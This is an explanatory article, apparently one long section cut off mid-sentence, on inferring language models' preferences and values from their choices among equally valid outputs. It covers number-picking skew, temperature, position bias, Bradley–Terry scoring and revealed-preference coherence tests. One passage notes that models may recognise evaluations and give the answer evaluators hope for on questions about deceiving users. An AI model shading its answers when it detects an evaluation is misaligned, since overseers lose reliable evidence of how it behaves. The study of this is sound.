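# Measuring a language model's values through its choices among equally valid outputs

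## What a choice among equally valid outputs is

Thirty replies satisfy the request "Give me a number between 1 and 30", and nothing in the request favours any of them. But language models return some of these numbers far more often than others. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, put about 79% of its probability on 17. Qwen3-8B, a larger model of the same family, split nearly all of its probability between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%).

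A choice among outputs is underdetermined when the task's requirements leave two or more of them equally acceptable. Such choices are common in ordinary work. For example, a programmer may ask for a script without naming a language, or a model that acts through software may have two tools that do the same job. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of expecting parents asking for a baby's name, a task with many good answers and no clear winner. In these practical cases the options also differ in usefulness, familiarity and presentation, so it is hard to tell why a model favours one. For that reason, Huang and Liu used numbers as a simple case for tracing a choice through the model's internal workings.

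A model's choices among equally valid outputs may show its values, or only habits from training and the way someone laid out the question. Both interpretations start from the same set of probabilities.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. For a model that writes numbers digit by digit,

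P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stopping after "17").

The last factor is needed because "1" is both a complete answer and the beginning of "17". Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed such products directly for each integer in a range, using 18 lines of open models. The sum of the products is the probability that the model replies with a bare valid number. Dividing each product by that sum gives the number's share among valid answers, which can be much larger than the product itself. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, put only about 21% of its probability on a bare number from 1 to 30, because it tended to open with a word such as "Sure". Huang and Liu's 79% is likewise a share of the probability on valid integers, so a user counting replies might see a different figure.

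The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the lead of the most likely token, and higher ones narrow it. For example, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31 at temperature 0.5 and 55–45 at temperature 2. In Ansari's measurements, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the share of Qwen3-0.6B's most frequent number, 15, from 0.358 to 0.579. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token.

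A single reply therefore reveals very little about how a model distributes its probability. The answer 17 could come from a model that gives 17 almost all of its probability, or from one that gives it a thirtieth. A hundred identical replies under greedy decoding don't reveal much more, since they show which tokens were most probable but not by how much. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the greedy answers differed in 8 of 125 conditions because tiny rounding differences had decided near ties.

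Many separate calls at temperature 1 give a picture of the distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of several requests 200 times. Asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. For 1 to 10 it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin flip it answered heads in 85%. With 200 calls, chance can shift a figure like 78% by about six points either way. Rare answers are harder to estimate precisely. A number with a true share of one in thirty should appear three or four times in a hundred calls, but could easily appear once or six times. Ansari's direct computation avoids this noise. In the one check against real output, the favourite's share was 0.587 across 5,000 sampled replies, close to the computed 0.579.

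Jang and colleagues asked for random numbers, which is stricter than asking for a number. A model that always replies 17 to "Give me a number between 1 and 30" follows the instruction. But if the user wanted every number to have an equal chance, always replying 17 is a failure, even though each reply is valid on its own.

### How training shapes the distribution

Models acquire their probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so its probabilities follow what people tend to write. Later training pushes it towards replies that have been marked as good. Blumer and colleagues list the usual signals as expert-written examples, human ratings, ratings by other models, and automatic checks such as software tests or computer-verified proofs. Both stages affect which number a model gives when any number would do, even if neither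 includes a lesson about that choice.

Ansari compared 15 models before and after this later training, often called instruction tuning. The yardstick was total variation distance, which for the range 1 to 30 is

½ × the sum over all n of |P(n) − 1/30|.

The distance equals the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. An even distribution scores zero, and a model that always gives the same number scores 0.967. The distance rose in all 15 pairs. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.196 to 0.946, and the probability of 17 rose from 0.069 to 0.980. Later training did not shift every model toward 17, though. Qwen3-1.7B's most likely number was 17 at first, with a probability of 0.178, but ended up as 15, with a probability of 0.993.

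Jang and colleagues followed the same process through each training stage of OLMo-2, whose developers have released every intermediate version. Their prompts named a target distribution, and they measured how far the model's answers were from it, averaged over five targets. The distance rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on comparisons between replies, and 0.442 after training on automatically checked answers.

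The sampling software is not the main cause of the uneven choices. A common setting discards the least likely tokens, which together hold the last 5% of the probability. In Ansari's data, it added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread. Raising the temperature is not a practical fix either. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top token was so much more likely than the others that recovering a requested 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the interface allowed at most 2.

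The distribution also depends on wording, so it describes a model and a prompt together. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.980 when Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", and 0.919 when the model generated its own opening. Huang and Liu's figure of 0.79 comes from different prompts, scored after the model's own opening words. Qwen3-4B favours 17 in all three cases, but the probability has no single value that holds for every prompt.

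### Slack, skew and preference

The valid set is the set of all outputs that satisfy a request, which here are the integers from 1 to 30. Slack is the freedom that a request, or a written set of rules, leaves to the model. It can arise because the rules don't cover a choice, as when a coding request doesn't specify a language, or because they conflict, as when one instruction calls for brevity, another calls for completeness, and nothing establishes which takes priority.

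Skew is the departure of a model's choice frequencies from equal shares over the valid set. It describes the choices statistically without explaining them. A disposition is any stable tendency in behaviour, whatever its cause. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, as identified from behaviour. Huang and Liu use "preference" more loosely, for any way a model distributes probability among valid answers in a given context, so a lean that disappeared when the wording changed would still count.

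A value is a general principle that explains many separate preferences. Suppose a model is offered pairs of equally permissible tasks, and it regularly chooses a clinic's scheduling problem over a casino's and a flood warning over a perfume advertisement. A principle of favouring work that helps people would explain both choices and predict new ones. A lean towards the number 17 is not a value in this sense, because it explains no other preferences. Terms such as "value" and "preference" do not imply that the model feels anything.

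### Revealed preference, picking and choosing

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of reading preferences from behaviour to economics in 1938. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes the original aim as the modest one of telling from a consumer's purchases whether a price change had left that consumer better or worse off. The wider proposal was to define preference through choice, without any reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version of the rule. Option X is at least as good as option Y for a chooser if the chooser takes X from some set that also contains Y. If the chooser also takes Y from some set that contains X, the chooser is indifferent between them.

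This rule must be adapted to be useful for language models. If a model answers "17" in 79 of 100 calls and "15" in the other 21, it has chosen each number while the other was available. Under the rule, the model would count as indifferent between the two, even though it chose 17 far more often. Researchers who study models therefore use how often the model chooses each option.

Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a revealed preference is. Some hold that it is only a pattern in choices. Others hold that preferences are states of mind that cause choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who hold this view usually deny that machines have such states but accept that a machine's behaviour can be interpreted as choice. A third group counts a preference as real when attributing it helps explain and predict behaviour. This last standard can be applied to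 a language model without first settling whether it has a mind, but it requires a supposed preference to predict something beyond the choices it was inferred from.

Samuelson's approach runs into trouble when the options are equally good. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking, which look the same to an observer. In the definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses among options when the selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and picks when they have no such differences in preference but must take one option anyway. Sunstein finds picking everywhere, from the grocery store to the voting booth.

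Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that when reasons fail to single out one option, the agent still picks through some causal process unrelated to reasons. The shopper, for example, reaches for the nearest can of soup. If the nearest can is always on the left, the shopper will take the left one every week, and an observer will record a regularity caused by the can's position rather than by anything about the soup.

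If the options are equal for the chooser, no preference decided the choice, so it seems to reveal nothing about what the chooser prefers. But if the choices are regularly skewed, perhaps the options were never equal for the chooser, even if they were equal for the person who made the request. Validity depends on the request, so knowing which outputs are valid doesn't settle whether a model has some further reason to favour one of them.

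A skew in the choices also cannot settle by itself whether the chooser has a preference. Someone who does not care which option they get may just as well take the same one each time, so Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, sees no good reason for economists' common assumption that an indifferent person will be seen to randomise. Danan gives the example of a shopper who always takes the basket with more goods in total and, when the totals are equal, the basket with more of the first good. This shopper may care about both the total and the first good, or may care only about the total and use the first good to break ties. Strictly, the shopper may even have no preferences at all and follow the whole pattern just as a way of picking. Although the behaviour is perfectly regular, only further assumptions about the shopper's tastes can rule out any of these explanations.

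People who study language models answer the puzzle in three main ways. Some think free choices show a model's dispositions most clearly, because the task doesn't force the answer. Others think these choices show habits of training and presentation, which appear because nothing of substance is at stake. A third group thinks values show only when a model gives something up for them, so a choice among equals, in which it gives up nothing, is the wrong place to look.

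## How repeated choices become a measure of preference

Holders of all three views have to turn counts of answers into a measure of preference before they can argue about what that measure means. The usual tools come from psychology and economics, where researchers had already faced a similar problem because people often answer the same question differently at different times.

### Worth plus noise

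A random utility model gives each option a fixed worth, v, and adds fresh random noise, ε, every time the chooser decides:

U = v + ε.

The option with the highest total wins. If task A is worth slightly more than task B, A wins most of the time, but B wins whenever its noise exceeds A's by more than the gap in worth. The probability of choosing A is therefore

P(A) = P(ε_B − ε_A < v_A − v_B).

To get a number out of this formula, one has to assume something about the noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that it follows the normal bell curve. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

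P(A) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and each σ is the spread of an option's noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this version to language models' choices.

The other common assumption is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. A Gumbel variable falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write out how this noise leads to a simple rule. First, hold option i's noise at some value z. Option i then beats option j if j's noise is below v_i − v_j + z. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that i beats every rival is the product of these separate probabilities. The last step is to average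 that product over all values of z. Substituting t = exp(−z) turns the average into the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/K. Here K is the sum of exp(v_j − v_i) over all the options, including i itself. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(v_i) gives

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_j).

Economists call this the logit rule, and psychologists call it Luce's rule, after Duncan Luce, who derived it from axioms about choice in 1959. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used for sports results and taste tests. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits Thompson and Singh (1967) with finding the link to extreme-value noise.

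The Bradley–Terry model is easiest to use on the scale of log-odds, or logits. If a model chooses A with probability p, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of zero, 70% has a logit of 0.85, and 30% has a logit of −0.85. Writing s for an option's score, the model then says simply that

logit P(A over B) = s_A − s_B.

Thurstone's version rarely leads to different conclusions, because the two curves, suitably rescaled, never differ by more than about one percentage point.

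Some researchers report the scores on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. They convert a Bradley–Terry score to this scale by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 174. An option rated D points above another has a predicted win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it, so with a gap of 600 points the higher option wins about 97% of the time. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every option changes none of the predictions.

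The formula can also measure things other than preference. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses it to place texts on a scale, for instance advertisements by how negative they are. A high score means that an option tends to win the comparison, but not necessarily because of a preference.

### Separating preference from position

Language models often favour an option because of where it stands in the list. Davidson and Beaver added a term for this kind of advantage to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) compares it to playing white in chess. With that term, the model becomes

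logit P(A over B) = (s_A − s_B) + δx,

where x is +1 when A comes first and −1 when A comes second. A positive δ means that the first place helps. Showing the pair in both orders gives two equations with two unknowns. Half the sum of the two logits is the preference score, s_A − s_B, and half their difference is the position term, δ.

Suppose a model chooses between two tasks 200 times. It chooses task A in 70 of 100 trials when A comes first and in 40 of 100 when A comes second. The logits of these rates are 0.85 and −0.41. The preference score is (0.85 − 0.41) / 2, or about 0.22, and the position term is (0.85 + 0.41) / 2, or about 0.63. With no position effect, the model would choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.22)), or about 55%. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 38 points, and moving A from second to first adds almost six times that many points to its lead.

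The preference could still be due to sampling error. The variance of a logit from n trials is roughly 1 / (np(1 − p)), or 0.048 for the first order and 0.042 for the second. The preference score is half the sum of the two logits, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of their variances, and its standard error is about 0.15. Its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.51, which corresponds to choice rates between 48% and 63% and so includes indifference (50%). The position term is more than four times its standard error, which is also about 0.15, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the position bias.

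If the rates stayed at exactly 70% and 40%, about 176 trials in each order would be just enough to exclude indifference. But rates vary from sample to sample, so a researcher would need about 360 trials in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of this size. A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can read the two rates directly instead of running repeated trials. Both methods test only one wording of the prompt, so neither shows whether the preference would hold under another.

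In this example, averaging 70% and 40% directly would also give 55%. The two methods diverge when the position effect is stronger. If A won 99% of trials in first place and 30% in second, the simple average would be 64.5%, but the logit correction would give about 87%. The higher figure is right only if position adds the same amount to the log-odds every time, which is an assumption about the model under test.

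Averaging a model's choices over both orders can also hide position bias. A model that chooses A in 90% of trials when A comes first and 10% when it comes second gets a preference score of zero, and so does a model that splits evenly in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses language models to judge pairs of research ideas, therefore reports separately the pairs whose winner changes with the order. It also counts each pair once, because treating the two orders as independent evidence would double the apparent sample. *Who can we trust?* (2026) makes a similar correction to probabilities instead of counts. In a consistent model, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to one. Position bias can break this rule, so the method makes the probabilities symmetrical before fitting scores.

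Another problem arises when one option always wins, because the odds are then infinite and the fitted score grows without limit. In such cases, *What Proves You Wrong* relies on rankings and does not interpret the size of the scores. Language models often cause this problem because they concentrate so much probability on one option. In Ansari's measurements, for example, Qwen3-1.7B gave one number a probability of 0.993. At that probability, about half of all samples of 100 replies would contain only that number.

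### Tests of coherence

Scores can represent a model's choices only if those choices are consistent. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, because each score would have to be higher than itself. Economists also point out that someone with circular preferences like these may pay a little for every exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money.

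A low rate of cycles can be weak evidence of consistent preferences, because random choices also produce few cycles. The three pairs among three options can come out in eight ways, and only two of those form a cycle, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's cycle rate with 25% rather than with zero.

Luce's rule leads to a stricter test. Under the rule, the ratio of P(A) to P(B) is exp(v_A − v_B), which does not depend on any other option. Adding option C should therefore reduce both probabilities by the same proportion. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reasonable choices can violate it. For example, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and then an otherwise identical blue bus starts running. Luce's rule predicts one third for each, but a commuter who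 ignores colour will still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses. A failure may therefore mean only that two options are close substitutes. The test is fairer when the added option is plainly worse than both originals, so that it gives no reason to reconsider them.

Choices under a budget allow a further test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Suppose a model has $9 to spend on food parcels and books for a school. When parcels cost $2 and books cost $1, it buys four parcels and one book. When parcels cost $1 and books cost $2, it buys one parcel and four books. Each purchase uses the full $9. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only $6, so the model's choice counts as a strict preference for the first basket. At the second prices, the first basket would have cost only $6, so the choice counts as a strict preference for the second. GARP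 rules out such contradictions, including those that arise across a longer chain of purchases.

Afriat's theorem explains why economists care about this axiom. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is some utility function that every choice maximises, given what the chooser could afford. The function can always be continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, which means that extra units never bring increasing returns. To find one, a computer looks for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase t, such that for every other purchase s

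u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

The number λ_t acts as the value of an extra dollar at purchase t. The choices fit a sensible utility function if and only if the numbers exist. When one such function fits, many others usually do too.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this type to evaluate and train language models. This is appealing because a researcher can generate thousands of budget problems and check the answers against each other without knowing which answers are right. The theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a model that passes cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. For models that fail, economists often use the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the school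 example the index is two thirds, since each rejected basket cost $6 out of a $9 budget.

Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, gifts to others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so contradictions had fewer chances to appear than in a larger test. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that asking a model to play a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Andrews suggests keeping the role fixed within each set of problems, since nobody would expect two people to share the same preferences. Andrews also suggests counting a contradiction between two paraphrases of one problem as a real failure.

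None of these tests examines what the preferences are for. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. For example, a model that always chose the option that harmed more people would have perfectly ordered preferences.

Simple habits can also pass these consistency tests. A model that always takes the larger number chooses 30 over 17 and 17 over 4. Its choices never form a cycle, adding 2 to the list doesn't change them, and its utility function is the number itself. A model that spends every budget on the first good in the list also satisfies GARP as long as the goods stay in the same order, because its choices maximise the quantity of that good. Even pure position bias can look like a ranking. If a researcher shows each pair once, with the names in alphabetical order, a model that always takes the first option will appear to prefer A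 to B, B to C and A to C, without contradiction. Reversing the order would expose the habit, but further transitivity tests on the same layout would not.

### Token probabilities as utilities

Buchanan and Foster apply these ideas to the probabilities inside a language model. The software divides the model's token scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities using exactly the form of Luce's rule. A model that answers with a single token therefore behaves as if each token had a utility equal to its score, plus Gumbel noise whose size depends on the temperature. Economists normally have to infer utility from choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly.

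The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a model writes, including the next word of a recipe, so it can't by itself show that the model prefers anything. Evidence of preference has to come from whether the scores stay consistent across questions, and Buchanan and Foster treat their axioms as tests of this consistency.

They asked twelve models, seven with open weights and five available only through their developers' interfaces, to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary, between 10% and 55%. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Most tests presented each pair in both orders and used the half-difference correction for position.

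All twelve models passed the simplest test by always giving the higher probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. Their choices also shifted smoothly as one portfolio gradually improved. Results on the other tests varied much more, as six of the models' scores show. In every column, 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Identical portfolios get equal shares | No cycles | Odds unaffected by a worse third portfolio |
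|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

The first column comes from questions in which A and B were the same portfolio. A model with no bias would give each letter half the probability. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means one letter received at least 95% of the probability on average. The second column counts only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as X over Y and Y over Z. Random choices would score 0.5, so even Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest score, did much better than chance.

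The shifts in the last column are harder to justify, because the added portfolio was worse than both originals and couldn't sensibly replace either. If every comparison had shifted by the same amount, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean the extra portfolio changed the odds between A and B by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the change would be only about 17%. The models mostly kept the same ranking from one question to the next, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were available.

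Position bias matters most when the options are close, which is the normal situation in an underdetermined choice. In their follow-up, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models chose the same slot in both orders, so that position decided the answer. This never happened in 1,260 pairs with one clearly better portfolio, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded higher return against higher risk and in 42% of pairs that the model valued equally according to its fitted utility. Buchanan and Foster at one point describe position bias as harmless because it takes over only when the two portfolios are identical and either letter leads to the same investment, but in these results it also decided some choices between different portfolios.

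The effect of position also varies, although the correction assumes it is constant. The average position term for Qwen3-8B was 0.30 on the main set of portfolio pairs but −0.97 on a random set from the same grid, so the favoured slot changed from first to second. Letting models reason before answering didn't remove the bias either. In three of the four models tested this way, the position term grew to at least roughly three times its earlier size, and in Qwen3-8B it changed sign.

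To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the dislike of risk. A β of zero would mean caring only about return. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Differences of this size can change decisions. Take one portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and another with 5% and 10%. Qwen3 (14B), with a β of 0.0033, would give the riskier portfolio a utility of 6.7 and the safer one 4.6. Ministral, with 0.0114, would give them about −1.4 and 3.6, and so choose the safer one.

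The robustness checks weaken the idea that models have a built-in attitude to risk. When the same portfolios appeared in a compact, table-like format, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, low enough to reverse its choice in this example. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60. Gemma 4's β was much steadier, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. β therefore describes some models well, but for others it also depends on how the question is presented.

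Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have particular values of β. On portfolio pairs that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. This is good evidence that the method can recover a stable preference when one exists. Both copies also did well on most of the coherence tests, partly because the training directly penalised position effects and shifts in the odds. One copy was almost risk-neutral and the other was clearly risk-averse, but both were coherent, which supports Andrews's point that coherence doesn't limit what a model prefers.

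### What choice rates leave open

We cannot separate the strength of a preference from the amount of noise using only a choice rate, even a perfectly stable one. Under Luce's rule with noise of size τ, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on (v_A − v_B)/τ, so doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every prediction the same. In the worked example, halving the temperature would raise the order-free rate from about 55% to 61% without changing how the model values the tasks.

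Researchers usually know the temperature, but they don't know how many units of token score correspond to one unit of worth. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, an extra percentage point of return, with the risk term held constant, raised Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s by only 0.04. Gemma may value returns far more, or its scores may be more spread out. Comparisons within one model are safer. For example, β is a ratio between the effects of risk and return, so scaling all the scores doesn't change it. Choice rates can also show that a model values one improvement twice as much as another, but not that it values either one more than a different model does.

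A rate near 50% may also mean either that two tasks are worth the same to the model or that the model has no way of ranking them. A forced choice hides the difference because every reply has to name a winner. Allowing the reply "no preference" helps less than one might expect, at least with people. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, which they did in 30% of their answers.

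If people chose the coin only when the patients were equal, the forced group should have split those cases evenly. Dividing the coin flips equally would give the more popular patient in each pair 77% of the votes overall, but the forced group gave that patient 83%. Leaving out the coin flips would give 89%, which doesn't match either. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people also choose the coin when the options are unequal. They discuss possible reasons, including conflict between an option's good and bad points and a reluctance to choose when neither option is good enough.

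Philosophers use a small improvement to test whether two options are equal or can't be ranked. Suppose a graduate can't say whether a job as a teacher is better or worse than one as a surveyor. The school then adds $500 to the salary. If the jobs had been equal, the extra money would make teaching better than surveying. But if the graduate prefers the improved teaching job to the original one and still can't rank it against surveying, the original two jobs weren't equal. Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth way for two options to compare besides better, worse and equal.

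*Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) gives a version that relies only on choices. If someone is indifferent between two options, one can replace the other in any set of alternatives without affecting the rest of the choice. If the person is undecided, some third option, such as the improved teaching job, will beat one of them but not the other.

For a language model, the test has to compare choice rates. Suppose a model chooses between writing reminders for a clinic and translating letters for a school, and picks each half the time. The researcher then changes the first task so that the reminders reach 20 more patients, and the model chooses this improved version over the original 90% of the time. If the two original tasks have the same score, the model should also choose the improved task over translating the letters 90% of the time. A rate of 55% would mean that no single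 set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three comparisons.

That result would still not prove incomparability. The two versions of the clinic task differ in only one respect, so the model may compare them with less noise than it compares reminders with letters. A researcher can try to separate the two explanations by raising the number of patients step by step. If the tasks are equal but the comparison is noisy, the model should choose the improved task more often from the first small improvement, however slowly the rate rises. If the tasks are incomparable, the rate should stay flat until the improvement is large enough to make that task better than the other. Telling a slow rise from a flat rate takes a lot of data. Distinguishing a rate of 52% from one of 50% requires about 2,400 replies.

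## The view that free choices show dispositions most clearly

Any capable language model asked to multiply 17 by 23 will answer 391, whether it is cautious or reckless, so the answer doesn't help tell the two kinds of model apart. People who favour free choices as evidence argue that competence is enough to explain a model's answer when only one is right. Something else must determine its choice among several equally good answers, and that may be a disposition.

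Probabilities can make the argument precise. Suppose model type X takes the more helpful of two permitted tasks 70% of the time, while type Y takes each task half the time. Both types multiply correctly, so a thousand correct multiplications leave the odds between X and Y unchanged. But each free choice of the helpful task multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each choice of the other task by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If a model takes the helpful task in 70 of 100 choices, the odds shift towards X by a factor of 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,700. The calculation doesn't show why X differs from Y, though. The factor would be just as large if X only tended to take whichever task came first, and the helpful one usually came first.

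A second argument starts from the fact that recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated. Many evaluations have an obvious good answer, so a model asked whether it would deceive a user to finish a job can give the answer its evaluators hope for, whatever it would do in practice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that this is less of a problem for experiments in which no choice is visibly the right one. For example, it is hard to see how a model could make a good impression by choosing a retail task over a manufacturing task.

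### Weak situations and innocent excuses

Psychologists have long made a similar argument about people. In 1977 Walter Mischel contrasted strong situations, which limit people's options and signal clearly what others expect, with weak situations, which leave people to decide for themselves what to do. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, recount his two examples. A traffic light is a strong situation, because its colour predicts drivers' behaviour better than their personalities do. A test in which people make up a story about an ambiguous picture is a weak situation, because almost any story is acceptable.

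In 1979 Melvin Snyder and colleagues studied how people choose when they have an innocent excuse. Each participant chose between two places to watch a film, one beside a person with a visible disability and one beside a person without. If both screens showed the same film, avoiding the disabled person would have been obvious, but if the films differed, a participant could appear to be choosing a film. Participants avoided the disabled person more often when the films differed.

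This kind of avoidance may depend on how people have to respond. In *Behavioral avoidance of contagious and non-contagious adults*, participants avoided a person with a broken leg when they made a behavioural choice. But avoidance was at chance level in a second experiment with a different response method, and the result for the broken leg was not significant in a third.

*Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions* (Dovidio and Gaertner, 2000) varied how clear-cut a hiring decision was. The study recruited 194 white undergraduates at an American college, 112 in the 1988–1989 academic year and 82 ten years later. Each student read interview excerpts from one candidate for a job as a peer counsellor. The candidate's record was strong, borderline or weak, and a list of activities showed whether the candidate was black or white. In earlier trials with no information about race, students had recommended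 the strong candidate 85–90% of the time, the borderline one 50–65% and the weak one 10–20%.

| Candidate's record | Black candidate recommended | White candidate recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91% | 85% |
| Borderline | 45% | 76% |
| Weak | 13% | 6% |

Only the gap for borderline candidates was statistically significant, and it was no smaller in the later group, even though self-reported prejudice had fallen. The students rated the qualifications of black and white candidates about equally, so race seems to have affected how they weighed the same record in making recommendations. Students who expressed more prejudice in a questionnaire recommended black candidates less strongly, but the questionnaire accounted for only about 6% of the variation (a correlation of 0.24).

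This supports the idea that discretion can expose a bias that mostly doesn't show up in clear-cut cases or answers to direct questions. But nobody could have found the bias in one student's decision, because turning down a borderline candidate is reasonable. Dovidio and Gaertner could detect it only because they changed the candidate's race at random and kept the rest of the record almost the same. To learn from a model's free choices, researchers need to vary the options in the same controlled way.

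Two experiments also can't show that personality generally matters more in weak situations. Cooper and Withey examined the evidence for this common belief and found it insufficient. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018), however, write that although psychologists often treat the idea as a truism, many studies support it in general.

The belief combines two claims. The first is that people behave more alike in strong situations, and the newer evidence mostly concerns this claim. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting situational strength*, tested it with 301 results from 25,670 people and described earlier support as inconclusive. *Unlocking personality*, which includes a meta-analysis of cooperation in economic games, reports that strong situations make behaviour in these games less varied, but not always when people can gain money by being dishonest. The second claim is that personality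 explains the extra variety in weak situations. This doesn't follow from the first, because people could also differ more in weak situations for passing reasons, such as mood or what they happened to notice. Similarly, language models' answers can vary more when a question is open, even if nothing like a value causes the variation.

### Twenty models that had to do what they chose

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this view, with 20 models from ten developers. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two options, named one on the first line of its reply, and then had to carry it out. Wang and colleagues therefore call the results revealed preferences, and they compare the method to economic experiments in which people receive what they choose.

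In those experiments people usually choose between sums of money or goods, which researchers can assume they want. Here the choice determines only which task the model has to do. That gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it matters to the model which task it does, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. In two of the three prompts, the model is also asked which option it would prefer, so the first line of its reply is a stated preference, although one it has to act on.

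Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options in each trial and computed Elo scores using a Bradley–Terry model with a position term.

In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing funny meanings for acronyms and composing one-sentence metaphors. The longer version always had twice as many items, and the choices ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160. Because metaphors take more words, the choices for that task ranged from 1 or 2 to 16 or 32. With five pairs of lengths and 30 trials for each pair, every model made 150 choices per task and 900 in all.

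A model might take the shorter version simply because it avoids long outputs. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues estimated how the chance of choosing the shorter version changed with the number of tokens it required, T:
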